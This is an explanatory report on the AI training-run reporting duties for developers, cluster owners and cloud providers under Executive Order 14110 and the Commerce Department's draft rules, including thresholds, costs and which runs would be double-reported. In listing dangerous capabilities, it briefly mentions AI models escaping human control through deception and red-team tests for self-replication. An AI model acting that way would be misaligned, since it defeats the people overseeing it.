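# Developer and cloud-provider reporting of AI training runs under Executive Order 14110

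## What did the order require developers, cluster owners and cloud providers to report?

*Executive Order 14110*, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", was a US presidential directive on AI policy. Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023 and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Most of the order concerned the work of federal agencies, but Section 4.2 covered private companies. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information about the largest AI systems from their developers, from owners of computing clusters big enough to train them, and from cloud companies that rent such clusters to foreign customers.

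An executive order can bind a private company only if a statute already gives the President that power. Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for developers and cluster owners, and on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 for cloud providers.

### Training runs and rented machines

An AI model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, that help determine how it responds to an input. Training sets those numbers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security drafted the rules under section 4.2. Its September 2024 draft, published in the Federal Register (2024), defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power." This definition covers both pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, and fine-tuning, the later adjustments that developers make to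 a model that already works.

The order measures the size of a run by counting arithmetic. One operation is one calculation, either on whole numbers (an integer operation) or on numbers with a fractional part (a floating-point operation). Training consists largely of one small step repeated an enormous number of times: multiply two numbers and add a third. The September 2024 draft counts that step as two operations. The total for a run then follows from four quantities:

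operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running time

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training run of 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips, then the cutting edge, running for 90 days at 34 percent of their peak speed.

One reason to pick out dangerous models by counting operations is that developers can estimate the count before training starts, which they can't do for the finished model's capabilities. Heim and colleagues also argue that new capabilities, and the risks that come with them, are likely to appear first in models that need a great deal of computing power.

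Few organizations own 60,000 such chips, and many developers rent them. This arrangement is called infrastructure as a service, or IaaS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the January 2024 draft of the rule for cloud providers, describes it as a way to run software and store data on rented servers without the direct cost of maintaining them. Executive Order 14110 took its formal definition from an earlier order on cybercrime, the White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021). Under that definition, the provider supplies processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources, and the customer can run software of its own choosing on them. The customer can rent a whole physical machine or a share of one. Either way, the provider keeps the hardware and meters its use.

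Some resellers open an account with a cloud provider and sell its computing capacity to customers whom the provider may never deal with directly. Some developers do not need an outside provider. Google, for example, builds data centers for its own AI products. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had close financial ties to the companies that supplied their computing power, Microsoft and Amazon.

### What a second report adds

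Heim and colleagues point out that self-reporting by AI companies may not always be reliable, because the companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. An unreported training run is a worse problem than an inaccurate report, because a government that relies only on developers has no reason to suspect that the run took place.

A cloud provider's billing records show how many machines a customer rented and for how long. Multiplying those by the speed of the chips gives the maximum number of operations the customer can have performed there. If a developer reports a run of 3 × 10^25 operations, but the provider's records show that it rented enough capacity for 2 × 10^26, the government can ask the developer what it did with the rest. The developer may have used it for several smaller runs, or to answer users' requests with a model it had already trained, so the gap does not prove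 that the developer lied. The records can also show that no run of 10^26 operations took place on the rented machines, if they could not have performed that many in the time available.

Comparing two reports on the same training run works as a cross-check only if the reports come from different organizations. A company that trains a model in its own data center could file both, but the government would still have only one organization's account. The problem is milder when the developer and its provider are separate but close partners. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where both profit from fast progress.

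The idea of using cloud companies in this way was already circulating when Biden signed the order. That month, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that sellers of computing power identify their customers, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government, much as banks do. Section 4.2 sets reporting duties for developers and cloud companies but does not instruct the Commerce Department to compare their reports. Heim and colleagues also observe that the order specifies no method for verifying what developers report. Officials could therefore have cross-checked the two sets of reports, but the order does not present this as the reports' purpose.

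### The developer duty

Section 4.2(a)(i) covers "companies developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". A dual-use foundation model, as the White House defined it, is a model that

- learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (that is, without people labelling the examples);
- has tens of billions of parameters or more;
- can be put to use in many different settings; and
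- performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health.

The definition's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model still meets the definition if its developer adds safeguards that stop users from reaching the dangerous capabilities.

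The companies had to report "on an ongoing basis" on three matters. The first was any current or planned work on training, developing or producing such models, along with the physical and cyber protections around the training process. The second was who owned and possessed the models' weights and how the company protected them from theft, since anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model.

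Finally, companies had to report how their models performed in red-team tests, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its flaws and dangerous abilities. The tests were to follow guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had not yet written. Companies also had to describe what they had done to meet safety objectives. Until the guidance existed, they had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run on four dangers: biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

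Because the order covered "potential" models, intent to develop them and planned work, companies had to report to the government before they had a dangerous model and before anyone could know whether it would be dangerous.

The order does not define "companies" or limit the term by nationality. Read literally, it could cover a firm in Paris, though the United States might not have been able to make that firm report. The September 2024 draft would have limited the reporting requirement to US persons.

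### The cluster duty

Under Section 4.2(a)(ii), anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" was to report this, along with the cluster's location and total available computing power. A cluster is a group of computers linked closely enough to work on one task. The duty applied to "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities", a wider group than the developer duty, which covered only companies. The owner of a large enough cluster, such as a cloud provider, would have had to report it even if the owner had never trained a model.

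Cluster owners' reports show the government where very large runs could happen, but not whether one is happening. The items the order lists do not include the names of the people who rent the machines, the work they run or the hours they use. Those items would be the same whether one developer rented an entire reportable cluster for three months or a hundred unrelated businesses shared it for that time.

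### The provider duty

Section 4.2(c) instructed the Secretary to propose regulations requiring US cloud infrastructure (IaaS) providers to report whenever a foreign person "transacts" with them to train a large AI model whose capabilities could be used in malicious cyber activity. The report had to identify the foreign person and disclose the training run, and the Secretary could require other information.

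The meaning of "foreign person" comes from the White House's 2021 order, where it is simply anyone who is not a US person. US persons are

- US citizens and lawful permanent residents;
- entities organized under US law, including their foreign branches; and
- any person located in the United States.

Citizenship therefore does not determine who counts as a foreign person. A French engineer living in Boston is a US person, and so is the Paris branch of a Delaware corporation. A company organized under French law and located in Paris is a foreign person, and if it rented an American provider's machines for a large enough training run, the provider would have to report the run. If a California start-up rented the same machines to train the same model, section 4.2(c) would require nothing of the provider.

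Section 4.2(c)(ii) sets a separate rule for resellers, because a US provider may not know who its resellers' customers are. Suppose a reseller in Singapore has an account with a US provider and sells some of its capacity to a developer in Dubai. The provider must forbid the reseller to supply that capacity unless the reseller reports each covered training run to the provider, which must then pass the report to the Secretary. The legal obligation falls on the US company, and the reseller complies because it would otherwise lose its supply.

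Such a report is of little use if the customer gave a false name, so Section 4.2(d) called for separate regulations requiring US providers to make sure their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign account holders. Resellers would have to record customers' names and addresses, means of payment, email and telephone details, and the IP addresses used to access the account.

The cloud-provider duty also took a different legal form. The order gave the Secretary 90 days to "require" reports from developers and cluster owners, but only to "propose regulations" for cloud providers. A proposed regulation isn't binding until the agency makes it final.

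### The thresholds

Companies needed a threshold for each duty to tell whether it applied to them. The White House wrote provisional thresholds into the order and left the Secretary of Commerce to replace them with better technical conditions as the technology changed.

| Duty | Provisional threshold in the order |
|---|---|
| Developer duty | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with more than 10^23 if it learned primarily from biological sequence data |
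| Cluster duty | Machines in a single data center, linked by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI |
| Provider duty | A model that requires more than 10^26 operations and whose training takes place on a cluster of the size in the row above |

The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the letters of DNA or the building blocks of proteins, was a thousand times lower than the general one and applied only to developers' reporting. For clusters, the September 2024 draft rule would have raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second and removed the single-data-center condition, while keeping the threshold of 10^20 operations per second.

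The figures for models and for clusters fit together by simple division. A cluster at the threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would need

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

to complete a run at the general threshold. It would reach the biological threshold in 1,000 seconds, which is under 17 minutes. No real cluster runs at its theoretical maximum for days on end. At the 34 percent that Heim and colleagues assume, the larger run would take about 34 days.

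To reach 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34 percent utilization, a developer needs a cluster with a theoretical maximum of only about 3.8 × 10^19 operations per second, less than two-fifths of the cluster threshold. A slightly longer run would cross the developer reporting threshold, but the cluster's owner would have nothing to report. Heim and colleagues note that the cluster threshold would miss some clusters capable of training the most advanced models. The order's provisional test for cloud providers joins its two conditions with "and", so a foreign customer's run of more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of this size would not have met it.

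In September 2024 the bureau judged that the minimum threshold for models exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and it estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds for models or clusters.

### From signature to revocation

- **30 October 2023.** Biden signs the order. In a letter to the Speaker of the House of the same date, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he reports that the cloud provisions rest on the emergency powers statute.
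- **26 January 2024.** Two days before the 90-day deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security issues a mandatory survey to companies it has identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models.
- **29 January 2024.** The Commerce Department publishes its draft rule for cloud providers, with comments due by 29 April.
- **11 September 2024.** The department publishes its draft rule for developers and cluster owners, which would put reporting on a quarterly schedule. Comments are due by 11 October.
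- **20 January 2025.** Trump revokes the order through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which lists it among dozens of Biden-era measures. The new order also directs two White House officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked measures and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

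## What would each report have contained, and which duty took effect?

Section 4.2 listed the subjects that companies had to report on and left the forms, deadlines and most of the detail to the Commerce Department. Its Bureau of Industry and Security drafted these in two proposals, published more than seven months apart. Neither appears to have become law. Developers still had to report once, in a survey that the bureau issued in January 2024, but cloud providers never had to report a training run under the order.

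### The developer's quarterly notice

Under the September 2024 draft (Federal Register, 2024), a developer would first have had to email the bureau if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to conduct one within six months. The emails would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. A notice sent on 15 April, for example, would have covered everything the developer planned up to 15 October.

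The email would only have had to identify the run. The developer would have given the details later, by answering a list of questions from the bureau within 30 days. Most of the topics came from the order: training, the model's weights and red-team tests. The bureau could also have asked about anything else relevant to a model's safety and reliability or to national security. It could therefore have asked when a run would start, how many operations it would take and which cloud company supplied the machines, but the draft doesn't specifically require any of these details.

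If the answers were incomplete, the developer had 14 days to send a fuller version. It had seven days to respond to requests for clarification, and the bureau could extend that deadline.

After giving notice, a developer would have had to send either a new notice or an email confirming that it had nothing to report in each of the next seven quarters. After seven consecutive quarters with nothing to report, it could have stopped writing until its next large run. The draft does not explain the choice of seven, but the requirement would have kept a developer in contact with the bureau for almost two years after its last large run. If an expected email did not arrive, officials would have had a reason to ask why, but they would have had no such prompt for a developer that had never given notice.

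### The cloud provider's report

In section 7.308 of its January 2024 draft, by contrast, the Bureau of Industry and Security specified most of the report's contents in advance and gave providers 15 days from a "covered transaction" to file. A covered transaction was a deal by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that results, or could result, in the training of a large AI model of cyber concern. The draft defined transactions to include proposed deals as well as completed ones, so a provider might have had to report a training run before it began.

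The bureau's examples include deals other than ordinary rentals. In one, an American company invests in a foreign company and pays partly in credits for its own computing infrastructure. If the investor has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits for a covered training run, the investment is reportable. In another, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign customer and expects the model to fall short of the technical conditions. If the company learns during training that the model will meet them, the deal becomes reportable at that point.

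A foreign reseller would have had the same 15 days to report to its US provider, and the provider would then have had to file with the department within 30 days of the deal.

The report had to identify the customer by

- name, address and, for an organization, the country or state under whose law it was formed;
- beneficial owners, the individuals who substantially control the customer or hold at least 25 percent of it;
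- means of payment, down to the credit card number or cryptocurrency wallet; and
- email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access.

It also had to describe the training run:

- the estimated number of operations;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- training practices, including the model of AI chip; and
- cybersecurity practices, including how the trained weights were stored and any incident in the past four years that gave someone unauthorized access to weights or source code.

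The draft leaves unclear whether the last item concerns the provider's own security or the customer's. A provider knows about its own past break-ins but would have to ask the customer about theirs.

More surprisingly, the list includes the type of chip but not the number of chips or the hours of use, which a provider can get from its billing records. An official could have estimated the number of chips from the number of operations, the dates, the type of chip and a guess at the share of peak speed achieved, then asked the provider whether the customer had rented that many. The draft allowed follow-up questions on matters of national security concern and gave providers 15 days to answer.

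The report also estimates the number of operations in advance. A provider had to correct a report within 15 days of learning that it had been "inaccurate when filed", but an honest forecast that later proved too low was arguably accurate when filed. Section 7.308 does not require a second report at the end of a run, so unless officials asked for more, they would have had only the provider's estimate of the operations, not a measurement.

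### Which entries an official could have matched

| Item | Developer, September 2024 draft | Cloud provider, January 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| First deadline | Next quarterly date | 15 days after the deal, or after learning of it |
| Who is training the model | The developer sends the notice itself | Customer's name, address and owners |
| Dates of the run | No fixed field; the notice looks six months ahead | Expected start and completion |
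| Number of operations | Notice shows only that the run exceeds 10^26 | Estimated total |
| Security of the weights | Follow-up questions | Storage, access controls and past incidents |
| Ownership of the weights | Follow-up questions | No field |
| Red-team results | Follow-up questions | No field |
| Chip model | No fixed field | Required |
| Payment details and IP addresses | No fixed field | Required |
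| Name of the cloud provider | No fixed field | The provider files the report itself |

If a run fell under both duties, an official could have matched the two reports by customer, dates and number of operations. Only the customer's identity was certain to appear in both, so the official would first have had to ask the developer for the dates and the number of operations. The field for beneficial owners would have helped when a developer rented machines through a subsidiary with a different name.

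The two drafts partly match on security. Both cover the protection of weights, but in different terms. The provider's draft had no counterpart to the red-team results. A company that rents out machines has no particular reason to know how its customer's model behaves. A developer's answers could have confirmed the payment details and IP addresses only if the bureau had decided to ask for them. Those entries mainly establish who the customer is.

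Without the cloud provider's name, an official could have had trouble reconciling the developer's report with the provider's. If a developer reported a run of 3 × 10^26 operations and a provider reported 1.5 × 10^26 for the same customer, the official could not have told whether one figure was wrong or the developer had split the work between two clouds. The official could have resolved this with a single question, but might not have thought to ask it.

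The two reporting schedules are also poorly coordinated. If a developer decides on 20 April to rent machines, signs the contract the same day and trains from 1 June to 30 August, the provider's report is due by 5 May. Because the developer decided after the April notice, its first notice is due on 15 July, halfway through the run. If the bureau sends its questions on 20 July, the answers are due on 19 August, three and a half months after the provider's report and less than two weeks before training ends. If the developer had made its plans a week earlier, its notice would have reached the bureau before the provider's report.

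### Where the provider's figures would come from

A provider had to report a covered transaction when it had "knowledge" of one. The Bureau of Industry and Security modelled this term on its export-control rules, under which knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable as well as certainty. Officials can infer this awareness from a company's conscious disregard of facts or deliberate avoidance of them. A provider that suspected a large training run and chose not to ask about it could therefore have broken the rule.

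A provider that asked the customer and received a plausible answer was in a much safer position than one that didn't ask. The draft sets no method for estimating the number of operations. In the bureau's simplest example, a foreign company contracts to train a model on an American provider's machines, and the deal is reportable because the model's technical specifications meet the conditions. Before training starts, the customer is the obvious source for those specifications.

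This weakens the cross-check, because a developer could give its provider a false figure and later give the bureau the same one, and the two reports would agree. A provider that calculated the total from the chips and hours it had sold would have given the government independent evidence. Either method would have complied with the draft, and an official reading the reports could not have told which one a provider had used.

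The bureau had evidently thought about how providers would detect covered training runs. The January 2024 draft also required each provider to run a customer identification program, a set of procedures for checking who its foreign customers are, and to certify the program to the department every year. On the certification form, the provider had to describe the "mechanisms, services, software, systems, or tools" it used to detect covered runs, but the draft set no minimum standard for those tools. A provider with an approved program against abuse of its services could be exempted from the identity checks and the certification form. It would still have had to file training reports, but not to explain on that form how it found the runs.

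Providers had to certify that each report was true, correct and complete. Civil penalties could reach $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a $100 million training contract, the maximum would have been $200 million. An individual who willfully broke the rule faced up to 20 years in prison. These penalties would have given providers good reason not to invent figures, but less reason to question figures supplied by their customers.

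### What the department expected the reports to cost

The bureau expected the developers and cluster owners above its thresholds, at most 15 companies, to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on their reports. With 15 companies, each would spend an average of about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time.

The bureau estimated that the cloud rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The lower figure is its count of the main providers operating in the United States. The bureau did not know how many of the 1,812 telecommunications resellers in a 2020 Census Bureau count resold cloud services, so the higher figure adds all of them. It thought most did not, and it described the cloud market as dominated by four large companies.

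The bureau estimated that a provider would need 20 minutes on average to report a training run. That seems short for a form that includes an estimate of operations and four years of security incidents, although the provider would already have the customer's details from the identity check. Elsewhere in the same draft, the bureau estimated that each affected firm would spend 28 to 80 hours a year on training reports and its foreign resellers' paperwork combined.

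The whole cloud rule would have cost companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The lower figure discounts one-time costs at 3 percent and the higher figure at 7 percent, but this affects the range far less than the uncertainty about the number of firms. At the upper end, $144.3 million, or 84 percent of the total, is for carrying out and updating identity checks, which are unrelated to AI training. Training reports and resellers' paperwork together account for $15.2 million, about 9 percent.

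The developers' 5,000 hours would cost between $590,000 and $785,000 at the hourly rates in the January 2024 draft, which are $118 for a manager and $157 for a lawyer. The bureau budgeted $409,200 for its own staff to review 500 notifications from cloud providers, but multiplying the staff numbers, hours and pay it lists gives $1,023,000.

### Which duty took effect

The bureau could question developers without a new rule because the Defense Production Act lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The bureau already used that power to survey industries that matter to defense, and it used the same power for the mandatory survey of 26 January 2024. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), published the same day, reports that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had announced the coming survey at an event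 at Stanford.

That month, the White House said the department was already compelling companies to report on their most powerful models, their safety tests and large computing clusters. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*, a law firm's commentary on the September 2024 draft, concludes that the statement apparently referred to this survey. If so, the duty to report clusters also took effect, but perhaps only for companies that were also developing or planning large models, because the bureau surveyed only those companies.

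The number of companies that answered the January survey does not appear to be public. Some did, since the September 2024 draft mentions "companies that completed the survey". The draft would have required them to report only what had changed since. The bureau's estimate of zero to 15 companies can't be used as the number that answered, because it covers companies above the thresholds in September, and the survey also went to companies that were still planning their models.

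Neither draft appears to have been finalized. The policy tracker AGORA still listed the September draft, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), as proposed when it collected the text on 15 November 2024. Trump revoked the underlying order two months later. The department had planned to finish the cloud rule in December 2024, according to *In-Transit Shipments, Import Restrictions, Export Controls Among New Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of the department's regulatory agenda by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

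Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the department's 2026 agenda, *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, mentions neither draft. The firm covers only rules that affect international trade, but its earlier summary included the cloud rule, so the omission suggests that the department has dropped the cloud rule. It does not show whether the department formally withdrew either draft. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* covers work planned from November 2025 to October 2026 and rules completed since the spring 2025 agenda, so an earlier withdrawal might not appear there.

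The department also seems never to have published the technical conditions for the provider duty. The January 2024 draft left them to later interpretive rules. Providers therefore had only the order's provisional threshold, and the duty it applied to did not yet bind them.

The identity checks are based on Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, before Biden's order introduced the training reports. Trump's revocation of Biden's order did not cancel the earlier order. The department could still require American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers, but nothing in the 2026 agenda summary suggests that it plans to finish the rule.

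## Which training runs would have been reported by both developer and cloud provider?

Very few training runs would have been reported by both. The Commerce Department's two draft rules would have required American developers to report their own runs and cloud providers to report those of foreign customers. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US person, so no single developer could be in both groups. A run could be reported by both developer and provider only if it involved both an American party and a foreign one. For example, an American developer might have a foreign owner or train a model for a foreign client.

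Even then, the two reports might not have been independent, because one company files both in the case that the bureau's examples describe most directly.

The cases below are based on an interpretation of draft rules, and several depend on words that the bureau left undefined. All of them assume a run of more than 10^26 operations on a cluster large enough for the provider's reporting duty to apply. This excludes smaller biology models, which only the developer had to report.

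### How the drafts divided developers

Executive Order 14110 on its own would have produced much more overlap, because its reporting requirement for developers isn't limited by nationality (Federal Register, 2023). Read literally, the order requires two reports whenever a foreign developer trains a large enough model on a big cluster rented from an American cloud provider. In most of these cases, the developer and the cloud provider would have been separate organizations.

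The Commerce Department removed this overlap in September 2024, when it limited developers' reporting duty to "covered U.S. persons". It wrote as if the order already contained this limit, describing the term in the Federal Register as including "all U.S. persons subject to the reporting requirements" of section 4.2(a). In the explanatory text before the rule, it also wrote of collecting information from "U.S. companies" whose models the defense industry might need.

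The two drafts' definitions of a US person differ only in the last item, on presence in the United States. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote "any person located in the United States", and it defined a person as an individual or an entity. In September it wrote "any person (individual) located in the United States". A French company with an office in San Francisco could therefore be a US person under the January draft but not a covered US person under the September draft.

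Law firms read this item differently. Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* (2024) says the January wording may cover many non-US companies with operations in the United States. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) and Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* (2024) read the September wording as also covering entities located in the country. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements* and a commentary published by Mondaq (2024) read it as covering only individuals, which the word in parentheses supports.

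Neither reading creates an overlap, because everyone covered by the September draft is also a US person under the January draft, and a US person cannot be a foreign person. On the narrower reading, the French company with the San Francisco office might fall under neither reporting requirement.

### An American developer with a foreign owner

A company organized in Delaware is a US person regardless of who owns it, so it must notify the bureau if it trains a model above the threshold. Whether its cloud provider must also report may depend on who owns the company.

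Under the January draft, a provider had to find out whether a new customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. If they were, the account was exempt from all the rules, including the training reports. An individual with a 25 percent stake or "substantial control" counted as a beneficial owner.

A Delaware start-up might have a French co-founder who holds 30 percent and has no green card. While she lives in San Francisco, she is a US person because she is located in the United States. If she moves back to Paris, she becomes a foreign person and the start-up's account no longer qualifies for the exemption. The same happens if an investor in Paris raises his stake from 20 to 26 percent. Providers had to require customers to tell them about new beneficial owners, so an account could lose its exemption in the middle of a training run.

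*The Long Arm of US AI Regulation Reaches Through the Cloud*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, explains that identity checks apply unless the customer and all of its beneficial owners are US persons. *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, likewise notes that providers must verify a customer if a foreign beneficial owner joins the account.

Even without the exemption, the provider had to report a training run only if the transaction was "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person". The start-up is not a foreign person, and a company does not ordinarily rent machines on behalf of a shareholder. The order's own wording is narrower, requiring a report when "a foreign person transacts" with the provider.

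However, the draft required the provider's report to name the "foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner of the customer". A separate line covers the beneficial owners of an organization, so this entry seems to allow for an American customer with a foreign owner. The draft does not settle whether providers had to report such a customer's runs. A provider would probably have reported them anyway if it faced penalties for a missing report but not for an unnecessary one. The government would then have received reports on the same run from both the developer and the provider.

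Developers and cloud providers may not often have reported the same training run. Few large technology companies have an individual abroad who owns a quarter of their shares, so the overlap would have depended largely on the meaning of "substantial control". Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) notes that the bureau did not define the term and invited comments on its scope.

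### An American subsidiary that rents for a foreign parent

A Korean company's Delaware subsidiary might rent machines from an American cloud provider to train a model for its parent. If the subsidiary's own engineers run the training, the subsidiary must report it as the developer. Whether the provider must also report is less clear.

The words "on behalf of a foreign person" seem to fit this arrangement exactly, but the January draft states the exemption for US persons twice, in different terms. One version exempts an account "opened for use by that U.S. person". Under that version, an account opened for the Korean parent's use would not be exempt, and the provider would have to report.

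The other version exempts the account from the remaining rules once the provider has verified that the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. The Korean parent is not a beneficial owner, because only an individual can be one. If no individual abroad holds 25 percent of the subsidiary through the parent or has substantial control over it, the subsidiary has no foreign beneficial owner, and its account would be exempt even though a foreign company owns all of it. The parent's chief executive in Seoul might count as having substantial control, but the draft gives no way to decide.

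Law firms also describe the duty itself differently. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) describes it as covering any transaction "between the provider and a foreign person", which would exclude the subsidiary's rental. Arnold & Porter keep the draft's wider phrase, "by, for, or on behalf of". Gibson Dunn was summarizing the rule for clients, so its paraphrase is weak evidence against the draft's wording.

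If the provider did have to report and the subsidiary ran the training, the two reports would come from different organizations. If the parent's engineers logged in from Seoul and ran the training instead, the subsidiary would have done little more than sign the contract. There would then probably be no developer report, because the parent would be conducting the run and it is not a covered US person.

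The subsidiary might also count as a reseller if it charged its parent for using the machines. The bureau treated American resellers as cloud providers, so the subsidiary could then owe its own provider report. If it also ran the training, it would report the same run as both developer and provider.

### An American company that trains a model for a foreign client

In Examples 3 and 4 of section 7.308, Corporation A, a US person, agrees to train a model for Corporation B, a foreign person. In Example 4, the computing infrastructure is in a facility that Corporation C owns. The bureau says that Corporation A "is responsible for reporting the training run" and that Corporation C is not.

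Corporation A is also conducting the run, so it must file a developer notice. If it has recently acquired the machines and they form a large enough cluster, it must file a cluster report as well. The government would then receive three reports connected with one training run, all from Corporation A. Comparing them might expose a careless mistake, but it would not provide an independent check.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also reads the draft as covering a US person who agrees to train a model for a foreign person. But the bureau's two examples do not fit well with the rest of the rule. Section 7.308 requires reports from providers of infrastructure as a service, whose customers can run software they choose. A client that orders a finished model does not necessarily do that, and both examples call Corporation A only "a U.S.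 person". If the bureau had applied its definition of a provider strictly, a company that only trained models to order would have had to file a developer report but not a provider report.

The result could be different if Corporation A rented the machines from an American cloud company. A is a US person, but it would be renting them to serve a foreign client, so the rental is arguably "for" a foreign person. If the cloud company knew about the client, it might have had to file its own report, independent of A's. However, A's account could be exempt if its beneficial owners were all US persons. Example 4 does not resolve the question, because Corporation C appears there only as the owner of the facility.

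Alternatively, the client could rent the machines itself and hire Corporation A to run the training on them. This is the clearest case of two independent reports, because neither reporting duty depends on the meaning of "on behalf of". The client is a foreign person with its own account, so the cloud provider must report the deal. Corporation A is an American company conducting a training run, so it must notify the bureau.

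### An American developer's foreign subsidiary

A branch is an office of the company itself, while a subsidiary is a separate company that the parent owns. If the London branch of a Delaware developer rents machines from an American provider and trains a model, the branch is American under both drafts, so only the developer reports the run.

If the developer instead forms an English-law subsidiary that has no presence in the United States, the subsidiary is a foreign person under the January draft and is not covered by the September draft, so only the provider reports. The group could therefore change which report the government received by choosing which of its companies rented the machines and ran the training.

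Steptoe and Winston & Strawn note that the September draft does not mention subsidiaries of US companies, and Steptoe infers that the draft does not cover them. In January, the bureau had similarly proposed to clarify that a foreign subsidiary of an American cloud provider is not a US provider. Several commenters had argued that the earlier order on cybercrime did not extend to such subsidiaries.

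The September draft does not require a parent company to send a notice merely because it owns the company that conducts a run. Both duties would apply only if the parent took part. If an English subsidiary rents the machines but the parent's engineers in California run the training, the provider would report the rental and the parent would report the run. The bureau did not define "conducting", so it is unclear how much of the work the parent would have to do. Launching and supervising the run would presumably be enough, but paying for it or supplying the training data might not be.

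A parent could also have had to describe its subsidiary's model even if it did not conduct the run, but only if it had another run or a large cluster to report. After a developer reported any large run, the bureau's follow-up questions had to cover the ownership and possession of the weights of "any dual-use foundation models". If the parent owned the weights of a model that its subsidiary had trained, its answers could have disclosed that model, and an official could have compared them with the provider's report on the rental.

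In either situation, the reports would come from different organizations only if the subsidiary rented the machines from an outside company. If the parent supplied them through its own cloud service, both reports would come from the parent.

### Employees and foreign resellers

The September draft applies to individuals as well as companies. An American citizen who leads model training at a company in Paris is a covered US person, and so is a French engineer who works for that company from Boston. If either of them is "conducting" the run, that person must notify the bureau, while the American cloud provider reports the employer.

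The bureau almost certainly did not intend this. The order's reporting duty for developers covers only companies, and the bureau counted only companies when it estimated who would have to report. But the draft has no exception for employees.

A different problem arises when an American developer buys American cloud capacity through a reseller in Singapore. The developer is not a foreign person, so the reseller has no foreign customer's training run to report. But the reseller is foreign, so on a literal reading, its purchase from the American provider is a transaction "by" a foreign person that could result in a covered training run. The provider would then have to report the purchase, and the developer would report the run.

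This reading is probably wrong, because the bureau wrote a separate requirement for foreign resellers to report covered transactions. That requirement would serve little purpose if the provider already had to report every reseller purchase that could lead to a large run.

### The cases compared

In the table, "possibly" marks a point that the drafts leave open. The column on independence assumes that both reports exist.

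| Case | Developer report | Provider report | From different organizations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American developer with a foreign beneficial owner | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| American subsidiary rents and trains for its foreign parent | Yes | Possibly | Yes, unless the subsidiary counts as a reseller |
| American subsidiary rents, foreign parent trains | Probably not | Possibly | At most one report is likely |
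| American company trains for a foreign client on its own machines | Yes | Yes, under the bureau's examples | No |
| American company trains for a foreign client on rented machines | Yes | From the same company under the examples; possibly from the cloud company too | Only if the cloud company reports |
| Foreign client rents, American company trains | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign branch of an American developer rents and trains | Yes | No | Only one report |
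| Foreign subsidiary of an American developer rents and trains | No | Yes | Only one report |
| Foreign subsidiary rents, American parent trains | Yes, if the parent is "conducting" the run | Yes | Yes, unless the parent owns the cloud service |
| Foreign developer rents, American employee runs the training | Only on a literal reading | Yes | The employee and the provider would report separately |
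| American developer rents through a foreign reseller | Yes | Probably not | Yes |

Gibson Dunn describes the provider duty more narrowly, which would remove most of the uncertain cases. The government would receive two independent reports mainly when an American company ran the training on machines rented by a foreign company. There may have been no such runs in 2024, because they would have required one of the few companies above the bureau's thresholds to train a model on a foreign customer's account with an American cloud provider.

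## Which training runs would have rested on one report, or on none?

For nearly every large training run, at most one organization would have had to report. An American developer would have reported its own run, but the American cloud provider it rented machines from would not have. If a foreign developer used an American cloud, only the provider would have reported the run. If a foreign developer used its own machines abroad or a foreign cloud provider's, neither reporting duty would have applied.

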